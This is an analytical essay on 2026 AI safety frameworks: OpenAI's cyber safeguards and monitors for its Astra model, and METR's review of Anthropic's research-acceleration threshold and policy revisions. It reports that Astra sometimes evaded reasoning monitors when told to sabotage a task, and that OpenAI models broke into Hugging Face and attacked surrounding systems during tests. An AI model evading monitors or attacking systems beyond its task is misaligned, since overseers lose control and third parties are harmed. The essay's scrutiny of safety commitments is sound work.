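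Some of the resulting safeguards applied only to cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the most advanced features to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. Other customers could use Astra for ordinary work. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 60% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, and makes the model refuse more when an account looks risky.

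Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from attacking a network on its own, so OpenAI also added safeguards that cover everything Astra does. These include isolated training environments and automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The monitors can also interrupt users whose long tasks have nothing to do with security. Suppose customers run a million tasks a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous tasks and about 1,000 harmless ones. A narrower monitor would interrupt fewer people but would miss an attack that began as an ordinary programming job.

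The monitors are also less dependable with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to sabotage a task. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was much less inclined to break security rules, so OpenAI's case for release depends more on Astra behaving well than on the monitors.

A model rated only High in cybersecurity could evidently do damage before release, so safeguards that began at the Critical threshold came too late for this kind of harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and its monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. After the break-in, OpenAI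 paused some training for two weeks and did not restart a large run until 28 August. In a later test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time.

### Anthropic's research threshold and METR's assessment

It is harder to date when Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated research. In May 2026 METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this category. The report cited a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

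In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

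METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These findings are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk is high.

METR published a fuller assessment on the same day, 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

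| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same comparison under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
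| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The last row matters because Anthropic's threshold requires double the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast, so the actual rate is 1.6 times the rate without AI. If progress were 3 times as fast, the same calculation would give 2.1. METR's central figures therefore put observed progress below the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that it could be above.

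On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, and acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger is runaway progress. But if Anthropic had crossed the threshold in mid-July, the announcement came almost four months late.

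Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) emphasises METR's finding that it had not yet seen a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and complains about the redactions.

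Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do less than the threshold's name suggests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company had already launched the security projects by April. The firmest new duty is an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends security against leading states and controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

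### From version 2.2 to version 3.4

Fourteen months earlier, the same crossing would have required more. The table compares the two versions of the policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, help for people with basic training | All CBRN weapons; ASL-3 filters and security | Chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential; same protections kept |
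| Weapons, advanced help | Substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes; ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined | New weapons made without a top specialist; protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses |
| Automated research, lower level | Doing the job of an entry-level remote researcher; ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks of misalignment are acceptable | No threshold |
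| Automated research, upper level | Dramatic acceleration; at least state-level security, and probably a written case | Replacing all researchers or doubling progress; security research, logs, tests and risk reports |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold, but regular assessment | No threshold |
| Safeguards not ready | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, or restrict deployment and further training | Delay only under certain conditions about competitors |

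Version 3.0 made most of these changes in February 2026 and also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

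Williams and Freund also point out that the old commitment was always conditional. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only in certain circumstances, whereas before it started with strong ones and could lower them if rivals did not match them.

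The critics' best argument is that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a promise under the old policy, which would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator. Anthropic is unlikely to face the same reaction if it admits to a high risk in a risk report and then justifies going ahead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep, and they value the new risk reports because the reports also cover some models used only inside Anthropic.

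That defence justifies dropping an unrealistic promise to pause, but it is a weaker reason for removing the lower research threshold, which required only a written case and security that Anthropic already had. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If Anthropic had been unable to rule it out, version 2.2 would have required the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, and these partly served the same purpose.

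### Waiting for competitors

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model over the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match their level of protection.

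Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, although that is when the public most needs a company to slow down. If three companies would each delay only after seeing the other two do so, none of them will delay. The policy still leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

Commercial pressure adds to the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as making automated AI research the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. If so, Anthropic's investors want it to reach the capability that its threshold marks as dangerous. OpenAI's pause in the summer is evidence that a leading company can slow down alone, but the pause lasted only weeks and followed an embarrassing break-in.

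### Justified and convenient revisions

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds, since tests become outdated and early wording turns out to be ambiguous. An outsider assessing a revision can start with its timing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company first applied ASL-3, and it removed the requirement that security withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was about to need the protection.

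A second check is to apply the old wording to the newest model. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its research threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Three months later Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to estimate the effect of coding agents. Kwa concluded that, on standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before, the agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. If the estimate is right, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold on the reading it rejected. The clarification may well have been justified, because the chosen reading better fits the worry about runaway progress, but a company that changes a threshold should publish whether it has crossed the threshold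 under both versions.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that only ever loosens its thresholds is probably doing so for its own convenience. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2026 it added a threshold for sabotage and gave its oversight trust the power to order outside reviews, but it also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal. The radiation commission, by contrast, based its cut in the eye-lens limit on published studies of cataracts that anyone could examine.

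A developer that provisionally treats a model as having crossed a threshold should accept every duty that a confirmed crossing would bring, including any duty to prepare for the next level. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the change. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word because it treated Opus 4 only "as if" it had reached ASL-3.

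By these tests, the February 2026 removal of the lower research threshold looks the most convenient of Anthropic's revisions. It loosened the rule when the company was finding it hard to rule out a crossing, and the reports that replaced the written case did not have to show that the risk was acceptable. The July revision looks better, although it took effect only a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed. Under that revision, AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count as a crossing. METR found that progress was speeding up, so the change probably did not affect the verdict.
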